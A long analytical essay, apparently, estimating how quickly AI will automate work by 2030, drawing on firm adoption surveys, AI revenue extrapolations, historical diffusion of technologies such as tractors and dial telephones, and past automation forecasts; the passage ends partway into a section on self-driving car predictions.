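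On that question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again, because a presidential order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have affected the answers much. Averaged over six surveys, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 28% of those with fewer than 100.

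Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they ask different people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Much of that gap comes from firm size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, calculate that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Some people also use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

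Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses whose owners had attended its training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Those owners are probably keener on new tools than most, which may have raised the figure.

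The surveys are much more consistent in showing that AI does little of the work. The executives who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Only 18% of the AI users among the business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their main operations. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but under 3% of tasks had half of the people doing them using it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that about half of the firms using AI in a February Census Bureau survey did not appear to use it for any task on the Bureau's list.

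Replacement is rarer still. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms used AI to help with tasks, while 2% reported that it had reduced employment. However, employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in their operations to support it. Once the researchers controlled for those two factors, workers' use of AI for tasks was not associated with falling employment. This is a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking may have turned to AI to cut costs, but it is what we would expect if displacement starts only when firms reorganise.

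### What firms have got out of it

About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, though almost a third of the firms didn't use it. The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to add jobs.

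Of the business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 93% said it had helped their business, but 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better, though successful firms may have more money to spend on it. According to Willison, the share of large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October 2026.

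Software development is likely to have weak links, because language models are already good at writing code, which is only one step in making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users, so a firm that writes code much faster won't necessarily finish products much faster. Even unlimited free software would add little to the economy under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so total output would rise by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% at their value of 0.3.

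The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In a series of studies titled "Canaries in the Coal Mine", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to track employment in occupations with different exposure to AI. The first edition, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) put the young workers' drop at 16%.

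Research in Denmark casts doubt on AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard studied workers two years after ChatGPT came out and found that chatbots had changed their tasks but not their pay or hours. According to a summary by Brüll and colleagues, the study was precise enough to rule out effects above 2%. This is strong evidence against large early effects, though an average over all workers can hide a fall in the hiring of beginners. It is weak evidence about 2026, because the two years ended before agents became useful.

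Another objection is that remote work could explain why young workers lost ground. The occupations most exposed to AI can mostly be done from home. If managers dislike training beginners over video calls, or can easily move remote jobs abroad, young people in those occupations would lose ground even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their first edition that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. That weakens the objection, though payroll records can't show why a firm didn't hire someone.

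Whatever the cause, the effect is too small to show up in the overall labour market. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks employment every month by exposure to AI and has found no break from earlier trends, according to Fortune. US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, about the same as before the pandemic.

### Extending the adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few potential users remain. A logistic curve has this shape, and the logarithm of its ratio of users to non-users, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount every month.

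The Census figure rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. In log-odds, that is a rise from ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516 to −1.266, or about 0.031 a month. At that rate, the figure would reach half of firms, where the log-odds are zero, in another 40 months, at the end of 2029. It would reach 80%, where the log-odds are 1.386, 44 months after that. The longer run of data to October gives earlier dates.

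| Data used | Half of firms | 80% of firms | Share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22% in eight months | end of 2029 | mid-2033 | 60% |
| 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months | turn of 2029 | autumn 2031 | 73% |

Two more months of surveys brought the halfway date forward by about a year, so a short series can't estimate that date precisely. Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate so far, if slightly low. Around the turn of the year, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to Bonney and colleagues, and it did. In July they expected it to rise by three percentage points over the next six months, and nearly all of that rise had happened by October.

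The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms without AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. A roofer who says so today may change his mind when his accounting software comes with an agent, but if a third of firms never adopt AI, adoption will never reach 80%.

Most importantly, the curve includes every firm that uses AI, however little. A restaurant that asked a chatbot to write one advertisement last week counts as much as a bank that has automated its back office. If 73% of firms use AI in 2030 and their staff use it as little as the executives do now, AI will have taken over almost none of the hours people work.

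### Extending the revenue curve

Revenue measures depth of use better, because customers pay more when AI does more. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, used it to estimate when AI could automate all remote work, by asking when spending on AI would match the world's wages for that work. He put US wages for remote work at about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests roughly $30 trillion worldwide, but he cut this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs.

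He measured spending by the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips run most AI systems. He extrapolated its growth and estimated that it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, in 2032 or 2033. The latest figures barely change that estimate. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% in a year, or $463 billion at an annual rate. To reach $20 trillion, revenue would have to grow 43-fold, which at 103% a year would take 5.3 years, until early 2032.

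The AI developers' own revenue gives a much earlier date. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $10.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $18.2 billion in the second. At that pace, their revenue would grow ninefold in a year and reach $20 trillion by the end of 2028. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then rose about 47% in the third, to roughly $17 billion according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). If Anthropic alone kept growing at the slower rate, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in spring 2030.

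The developers' trend line is the less believable of the two. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about 19 cents for every dollar Nvidia took in. If both trends continued until the end of 2028, the two developers would take in about nine dollars for every Nvidia dollar, so customers would have to pay far more for the work each chip does. Erdil found that revenue per chip did not grow between the release of ChatGPT and early 2025, even though models got much better. At that point it was about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to the world's average output per person.

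The developers' numbers are also harder to check. The latest figures from both Nvidia and Anthropic are unaudited, because auditors sign off on annual accounts but not quarterly ones. OpenAI's figures come from press reports, because its filing for a stock market listing in June was confidential, as Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* notes. Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated, with its five largest customers providing about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

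Growth like this usually slows. Erdil's example is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice more, after inflation. AI revenue faces a stricter limit, because $20 trillion is almost a fifth of the world economy. Erdil therefore preferred a forecast in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If Nvidia's next doubling takes a year, the following three take 1.4, 2 and 2.9 years. Applying this slowdown to the 2026 figures brings the three lines much closer together.

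| Revenue extended | No slowdown | Growth falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | turn of 2032 | about 2040 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at their pace in early 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2039 |
| Anthropic, at its pace in the third quarter | spring 2030 | about 2045 |

So far Nvidia has not slowed as Erdil feared. When he wrote, its annualised revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion each quarter. Over the past year it has grown by an average of $59 billion a quarter, calculated from Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, which would be a rise of 12%, after 20% in the last one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again at the end of the year.

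The $20 trillion threshold is a bigger source of uncertainty than the growth rate. Revenue understates how much work AI replaces if AI costs less than the workers, which is the usual reason to buy it. If AI did remote work for a tenth of the wages, $2 trillion would be enough, and Nvidia would reach that in autumn 2028. Revenue overstates replacement when customers pay for help with work they still do, or for things nobody was paid to do before, and the surveys suggest that most current use is of this kind. Nvidia's sales also reflect expected demand, because cloud companies buy chips before they know whether anyone will pay for the work those chips do.

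Erdil himself concluded that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, in the mid-2040s, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He supported this with a separate estimate, which assumed that AI would need at least as much computing power as human brains use. He calculated that if chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years spending $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of every human brain combined. But most people don't work remotely, so matching the brains of those who do would take far less computing power and could happen years earlier. The amount of computing a brain does is also uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

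## How long earlier technologies took to replace labour

Two or three years of data on AI can't show how its spread will end. Earlier technologies have much longer records, which can supply a base rate, or how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. The periods below start at each technology's first commercial use, which often came years after its invention. The relevant durations for a 2030 forecast are how long the technology then took to spread and how long it took for most of the people whose work it did to leave that work.

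### Electric motors

In 1900 steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in US factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

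Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Only this last change let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings that no longer had to hold up the shafting.

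In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David (1990). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. They attribute the delay largely to old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

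Most of the benefit arrived between 1919 and 1929, when manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over the previous thirty years or so. Rising pay probably helped. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

Even so, factories kept their workers. In Devine's figures, output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while total hours of work fell by 5%. By 1948 hours were a third higher than in 1929. The electric motor mainly replaced the steam engine, and the labour it saved went into making more goods.

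### Tractors

Tractors replaced American farm workers over half a century. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* covers the years from 1910, when tractors were new, to 1960. Over that period, the number of farm workers fell from 11.67 million to 5.97 million. The number of horses and mules fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The hours people worked on farms stayed roughly constant until 1930, then fell by 76% over the next forty years.

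Many economic historians have thought that farmers were too slow to adopt tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. She blamed poor access to credit. Warren Whatley argued that tenant farming discouraged the use of tractors on southern plantations.

Manuelli and Seshadri think farmers mostly adopted tractors when it was profitable to do so. In their model, farmers can rent any equipment they like and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers. In the model, tractors spread slowly at first because early ones were poor and farm labour was cheap. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses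 took more labour to work than tractors, so they stopped being worth keeping as wages rose in the 1940s. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimated some of the model's parameters from data for the same period.

If farmers waited because tractors were not yet worth the money, a technology that improves and gets cheaper as fast as AI should spread much sooner. If credit and the organisation of farms held them back, better machines would have helped less. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that changes in the price of horses also delayed the switch to tractors. Something similar could slow the adoption of AI if it pushes down pay in an occupation, because the remaining workers would become cheaper to keep.

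### Telephone exchanges

Telephone switching looks like an ideal job to automate. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and by the 1920s they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, then the largest US employer. Almon Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889. The first US exchange to use one commercially opened in 1892, according to Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology*.

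AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved service. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, on 8 November 1919 (AT&T, *100 years ago*, 2019). About 12% of the telephones in its Bell System were automatic at the end of 1925, based on figures in Time's *Business* pages. The share reached 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchange became automatic in 1978.

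Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators when it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. Their main answer is that operators did much more than connect calls. They also timed calls for billing, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and helped callers who were stuck. To replace them, AT&T had to rewire exchanges, issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices. In big cities, where callers asked for exchanges by name, it also had to assign letters to the digits on the dial so that callers could dial those names.

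City size determined much of the remaining delay. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has about 2,000 times as many as one with 1,000. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in large cities long before it did in small towns. By 1940 automatic switching had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study but only 7% of places outside the top 500.

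When a city did switch, the number of operator jobs fell abruptly. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the actual fall as nearly 50%, though their estimate of −0.443 on a logarithmic scale converts to about 36%. Long-distance calls and enquiries still needed operators. Nationally, the number of calls kept growing, and the telephone industry employed 19% more women in 1937 than in 1917, before AT&T began automating.

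At the peak, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, according to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that dial service eliminated most of these jobs in the cities that adopted it, but that the next generation of young women was just as likely to be employed. Secretarial, restaurant and other service jobs replaced the lost ones. But ten years later, women who were already operators when dial service arrived were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

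### Locomotives and containers

American railways kept employing firemen, who tended the boilers on steam engines, for decades after diesel locomotives made the job unnecessary. Diesels entered commercial service in 1925, shunting wagons in rail yards, and by about 1960 steam had almost vanished from the main lines. Manuelli and Seshadri cite an estimate that diesels took 25 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, compared with 54 years for steam locomotives. But in 1937 the unions won an agreement that kept a fireman on most diesels. The railways could start removing most of the firemen from freight and yard engines only after Congress imposed arbitration in 1963.

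The shipping container displaced labour faster than any other technology covered here. In April 1956 the trucking magnate Malcom McLean sent 58 containers by ship from Newark to Houston. By the usual account, loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton at the time, while loading his containers cost about 16 cents a ton. Despite that saving, containers were not widely used until there were specialised ships, ports with suitable cranes and a standard container size, and shipping companies and governments settled the size only in the late 1960s. Unions also bargained hard, and on the US West Coast employers paid into a fund for dockworkers in return for the freedom to mechanise.

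Britain had roughly 80,000 registered dockworkers in the mid-1950s, fewer than half as many twenty years later, and under 10,000 by 1989. Shipping containers made much of the old work unnecessary, while forklifts and bulk handling also contributed to the decline by saving labour.

### Cash machines and robots

Cash machines do part of a bank teller's job. The United States got its first one in 1969 and had about 400,000 by 2010. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Those figures imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7%, while the number per branch fell by 35%. Cash machines were only part of the reason banks opened more branches, because new laws that let banks expand across state lines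 also encouraged it.

People often cite this example as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs, but US teller employment has fallen by more than a third since 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone. The cash machine had automated one task within the branch, while phone banking reduced the need to visit a branch at all.

Industrial robots have spread more slowly still. General Motors put the first one to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961. In 2023 manufacturers worldwide had 162 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Robots have measurably reduced employment where they are common. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand US workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Robots now do nearly all the work in a few narrow jobs, such as welding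 car bodies. But a robot that can weld doors still can't fit the wiring, so people or simpler machines still do most factory work.

### The dates together

Some of these dates are approximate, especially those for containers and cash machines. The last column shows whether employment in the affected work fell by half or more, from any cause. The period for switching starts in 1919 because earlier equipment had not worked well enough for a large network.

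| Technology | Commercial use | Half of full use | Nearly full use | Most labour gone from its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor, US factories | 1883 | 1919 (36 years) | after 1929 (over 46 years) | no |
| Tractor, US farms | about 1910 | about 1945 (35 years) | about 1960 (50 years) | about 1960 (50 years) |
| Automatic switching, Bell System | 1919 | about 1936 (17 years) | 1978 (59 years) | not within 20 years |
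| Diesel locomotive, US railways | 1925 | about 1950 (25 years) | about 1960 (35 years) | firemen, late 1960s (over 40 years) |
| Shipping container | 1956 | 1970s (about 20 years) | 1980s (about 30 years) | British docks, 1970s (under 20 years) |
| Cash machine, US banks | 1969 | late 1990s (almost 30 years) | about 2005 (36 years) | no |
| Industrial robot, all manufacturing | 1961 | not yet | not yet | no |

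None of the seven technologies displaced most of the labour in its field within ten years. Only the shipping container did so within twenty, if we attribute the whole fall in dock labour to it.

The probability could be above zero even though the count is zero out of seven. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives one in nine, or 11%, for both five and ten years, and two in nine, or 22%, for twenty. The five-year and ten-year figures are equal only because the sample is too small to tell them apart. Spreading the 22% evenly over the twenty years gives better estimates for the shorter periods.

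If AI's spread is dated from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it will have lasted eight years by the end of 2030, and the chance that AI will have displaced most of the labour in a typical field by then is about 10%. If it is dated from mid-2025, when agents were beginning to handle longer office tasks, the chance is about 7%. Both figures probably overstate what this record implies, because displacement usually comes late in a technology's spread. For most physical work, the spread has arguably not begun, since no robot yet does the work well enough to sell.

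Famous examples may also be slower than average, because slow adoption is puzzling and historians write about it for that reason. Autor and Thompson mention a faster case, the British handloom weavers, whom factories "quite rapidly wiped out" after 1815. Cotton handloom weaving employed around 240,000 people in 1830 and roughly half as many by 1840. Counting from around 1820, when power looms were becoming practical, this is a second case of displacement within about twenty years. Including it would bring the total to two of eight cases within twenty years, with still none within ten.

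### Larger samples

Studies of many technologies mostly measure adoption, not displacement, and they also find that adoption is slow. One that Manuelli and Seshadri cite covers 21 innovations, which took 15 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of full use. Another covers 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. The share of US firms using AI is rising faster, and will go from 10% to 90% in roughly 9 to 12 years if it follows the curves fitted earlier to the Census data. Hybrid corn spread at a similar pace, taking 4 to 12 years depending on the region, but farmers could plant it without changing much else.

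In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated each country's adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival there. Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so the economists inferred it from the curve of later use, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of telephones. In their model, each technology is a series of improving versions. A country that starts late has fewer of those versions in use at first, which changes how sharply its curve bends. Heavier or lighter use moves the whole curve up or down without changing the bend, so Comin and Hobijn could estimate the lag from the bend.

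The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 45 years, but it has shrunk. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. Over a century, that trend would remove 43 years, nearly the whole average lag. Generative AI fits this pattern, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But the lag only measures when a technology arrives, which is a poor guide to how much work it does. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had converged while the intensity of use had diverged.

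Change across whole economies was slower still. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, about 21% in 1930 and 4% in 1970. Machines were one cause of the decline, but better seed and fertiliser also raised output, and people spent a shrinking share of their income on food.

Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Bessen went through the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that by 2010 automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Others disappeared because demand for the service fell or the technology behind them became obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators. But an occupation that has lost 95% of its workers still counts as surviving, so this doesn't rule out mass displacement.

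Work has changed far more than the list of occupations suggests. Autor and several colleagues compared job titles in successive census indexes and found that 60% of jobs in 2018 were of kinds that had appeared since 1940. Spread evenly over those 78 years, new kinds of work replaced about 1.2% of the older kinds each year, or less than 5% in four years. New work has created many jobs over a lifetime, but at its past speed it could not absorb half the workforce by 2030.

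Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates for US business imply that, across all fields, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. At that pace, machines would take over 7% of today's human tasks in four years and half of them in 40. Broad automation by 2030 would require a rate about ten times as high.

### Whether AI belongs in this group

These numbers help forecast AI's effect on work only if the earlier technologies are comparable to AI. There are several reasons to expect AI to replace labour faster than they did.

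One reason AI could spread faster than earlier technologies is that most of the equipment is already on people's desks. Factory owners had to build new factories to get the full benefit of electricity, and AT&T had to rewire its exchanges, but an accountant can start using an AI agent immediately on an existing computer. AI needs enormous data centres, but a few companies build them for everyone. Small firms can rent the same models as large ones and pay only for what they use, whereas small towns waited decades for dial telephones because the equipment wasn't economical at their scale. Small firms still use AI less than large ones, however, so price is evidently not the only factor.

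People have also taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, and found that 39% had used generative AI. About 20% used a personal computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its first one. When the economists repeated their survey in August 2025, 55% had used generative AI.

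Adoption rates were much closer at work, where 28% of employed people used generative AI in the 2024 survey and 25% used a computer in 1984. Generative AI's large overall lead comes from use at home, where a chatbot is free to try and a computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars. The comparison also depends on the start dates chosen, because small computers were on sale for several years before IBM's, and developers had access to language models before ChatGPT.

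Workers adopted the personal computer quickly, but it displaced them slowly. A quarter of workers used a computer within three years of the IBM PC's launch, yet employment of accounting clerks, whose work was well suited to computers, fell by only about a third over about four decades. Bick and colleagues estimated that in August 2025 workers were using generative AI during 5.7% of their working hours. Even if AI fully replaced people in those hours, that would be about a ninth of what broad automation requires.

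AI also differs from every technology in the table because it might help to install itself. An AI agent could connect old software to new, clean up a firm's records, write procedures and train staff. These tasks are much of what makes reorganisation slow.

How much AI can speed up adoption depends on how much of the delay comes from technical work. Suppose a firm needs twenty years to adopt a technology fully, ten for technical work and ten for negotiating with staff, winning over customers and satisfying regulators. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls to 11 years, and even if AI did it instantly, the firm would still need ten. These figures are invented, but history suggests that the non-technical part is often large. For example, American railways had nearly all the diesels they needed by 1960, but removing the firemen from them took an act of Congress.

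Technical change can be slow even when the new equipment is electronic. US telephone companies began reporting electronic switches, which are essentially specialised computers, in 1968. According to Purple Motes, the switches took about two decades to reach 75% of telephones, even though nobody had to be taught to dial any more. The companies had to buy and install new hardware, so office software should spread faster.

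New firms can avoid much of the delay. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website argues that existing companies are built so thoroughly around human workers that they need redesigning before they can exploit automation. A firm that starts with AI has no old structure to redesign. Similarly, the factories that benefited most from electricity were new ones. However, new firms need years to win customers from established ones. For AI to do most work by 2030, new firms would have to grow unusually fast, or established firms would have to reorganise out of fear of them.

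The same page suggests that a crisis can suddenly increase the use of existing technology. The pandemic did this for remote work. But crises have also slowed automation. AT&T planned few conversions to dial after the Great Depression began, and wartime restrictions on copper almost stopped them in the 1940s. A financial crisis before 2030 could push employers to cut staff but also sharply reduce funding for AI.

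AI's advantages justify a higher estimate than the 7% to 10% in the table for any field where the work is digital, mistakes do little harm and few rules apply. Translation and customer support may meet these conditions. AI's advantages justify a much smaller increase for medicine, law or any physical work.

Generalising from one field to the whole economy is harder, because no past technology has replaced labour in all fields at once. Electricity came closest in reach, but it mostly changed how people worked. The historical record therefore provides no base rate for broad automation within a few years.

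The chance that most work will be automated by 2030 depends partly on whether fields are automated independently or together. Suppose the economy consists of ten equally large fields, each with a 10% chance of losing most of its labour to AI by the end of 2030. If the fields are independent, the chance that at least five lose most of their labour is about one in 600. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and nothing else, it is 10%. Past technologies look more like the first case, since better tractors did not help automate telephone exchanges. AI is closer to the second case than they were because one model can serve many fields, but each field still has its own laws, customers and physical work.

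When dial telephones arrived, young women who would have become operators found work as typists and waitresses, jobs the new switches could not do. That history is less reassuring about a technology that spreads through many fields at once, because displaced workers would have fewer places to go and there is no precedent for how quickly new work would appear for them.

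## How earlier forecasts of automation turned out

For about a century, people have predicted when work would be automated, and many of those dates have passed. To judge the forecasts fairly, we have to check what each forecaster claimed, and whether the claim was about what machines would be able to do or how widely they would be used.

### Keynes and Simon

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would have a standard of living four to eight times as high and work about 15 hours a week. His deadline is 2030, the same as Khosla's. The income forecast has been accurate so far. After inflation, output per person is about six times its 1930 level in the US and nearly five times in Britain.

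The forecast of hours has not. A full-time week was around 48 hours when Keynes wrote, and employees of private US firms now average about 34, part-timers included. That is roughly two-fifths of the fall he expected. He judged well how much more people would produce per hour, but he thought they would take the gain as free time, and they mostly took it as more goods and services. (They also study for longer and live longer in retirement, so weekly hours understate the gain in leisure.)

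Herbert Simon, who co-wrote one of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 the best AI on the market was the expert system, and no machine could tidy a kitchen. An earlier forecast gives a better idea of the size of his error. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

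Simon's forecast about employment was much more accurate. He did not expect capable machines to put most people out of work, because a firm with a limited number of machines gains the most by using them where their advantage over people is largest, and it can still profit from employing people for the other work.

### The 47% of Frey and Osborne

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Journalists have repeated the number ever since, usually without explaining the method.

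Frey and Osborne held a workshop with machine-learning researchers, where they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not by asking whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the job's tasks if enough data were available. They then took nine scores for each occupation from the O\*NET database, covering aspects of work they expected to be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained an algorithm on the scores and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations was automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

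An algorithm trained on the opinions of one group of people in one year produced nine-tenths of Frey and Osborne's ratings. The ratings also estimate what machines could do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance.

Frey and Osborne's forecast window runs from 2023 to 2033. US employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, which refutes the popular version of the forecast but not the published one. The ratings of individual occupations are a better test. Frey and Osborne rated waiters at 94% and cashiers at 97%, yet no machine could do the whole of either job in 2023. They rated writers and application software developers at about 4%, and language models can now do a large part of both jobs. They expected both creative work and skilled handwork to slow automation,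 but only the handwork has.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different tasks. They kept the Oxford labels but used a survey of what individual workers do, and the estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. The estimate depends so much on the unit of analysis that neither figure is strong evidence of how many jobs are at risk.

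### McKinsey's forecast for 2030

In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that "between almost zero and 30 percent" of the hours people work worldwide could be automated by 2030, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages*. The midpoint was 15%.

The forecast's range starts near zero, which makes it hard to get wrong. Nobody measures automated hours directly, so people will argue about its accuracy even in 2030. The midpoint was less dramatic than it sounded. Machines would take over about 20% of human tasks in 13 years at the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for US business since 1950. Only broad automation, which requires automating more than half of all hours, would clearly prove the forecast wrong.

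McKinsey has since brought its dates forward.

| Published | Estimate | Area |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | half of work activities automated around 2055, give or take 20 years | world |
| late 2017 | almost zero to 30% of hours by 2030 | world |
| June 2023 | half of work activities automated around 2045 | world |
| July 2023 | up to 30% of hours by 2030 | US |
| September 2026 | more than half of hours by 2035 | US |

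The last row comes from *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035* (Estrada, 2026), which also puts the figure for office support at about 80%. Between 2017 and 2026, the forecast date for automating half of all work moved about 20 years closer. Part of that shift comes from the change of area to the United States, where high wages make automation pay off sooner. Part may come from the word "could", which leaves open whether the estimate is about capability or adoption.

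McKinsey's estimates of what technology could automate, leaving adoption aside, have changed much less. In 2017 it estimated that technology already demonstrated could in theory automate about half of the activities people are paid to do. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at about 57% of US working hours and warned that adoption could take decades. The definitions differ somewhat, but the 2017 estimate was probably too high, since the figure rose by only about seven points over a period in which AI became able to write essays and software.

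The September 2026 report also shows that the number of work hours automated can differ greatly from the number of jobs lost. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, or about 23% of current employment, while growth adds more than 40 million. They expect 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) to need a new occupation. They acknowledge that these figures come from a model. The job gains are more speculative than the losses, and include some jobs that AI is supposed to create but nobody can yet describe.

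### Drivers

The most confident dated forecasts of the 2010s were about self-driving cars. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of cars without steering wheels for ride services in 2021, and Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be in self-driving cars by then. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

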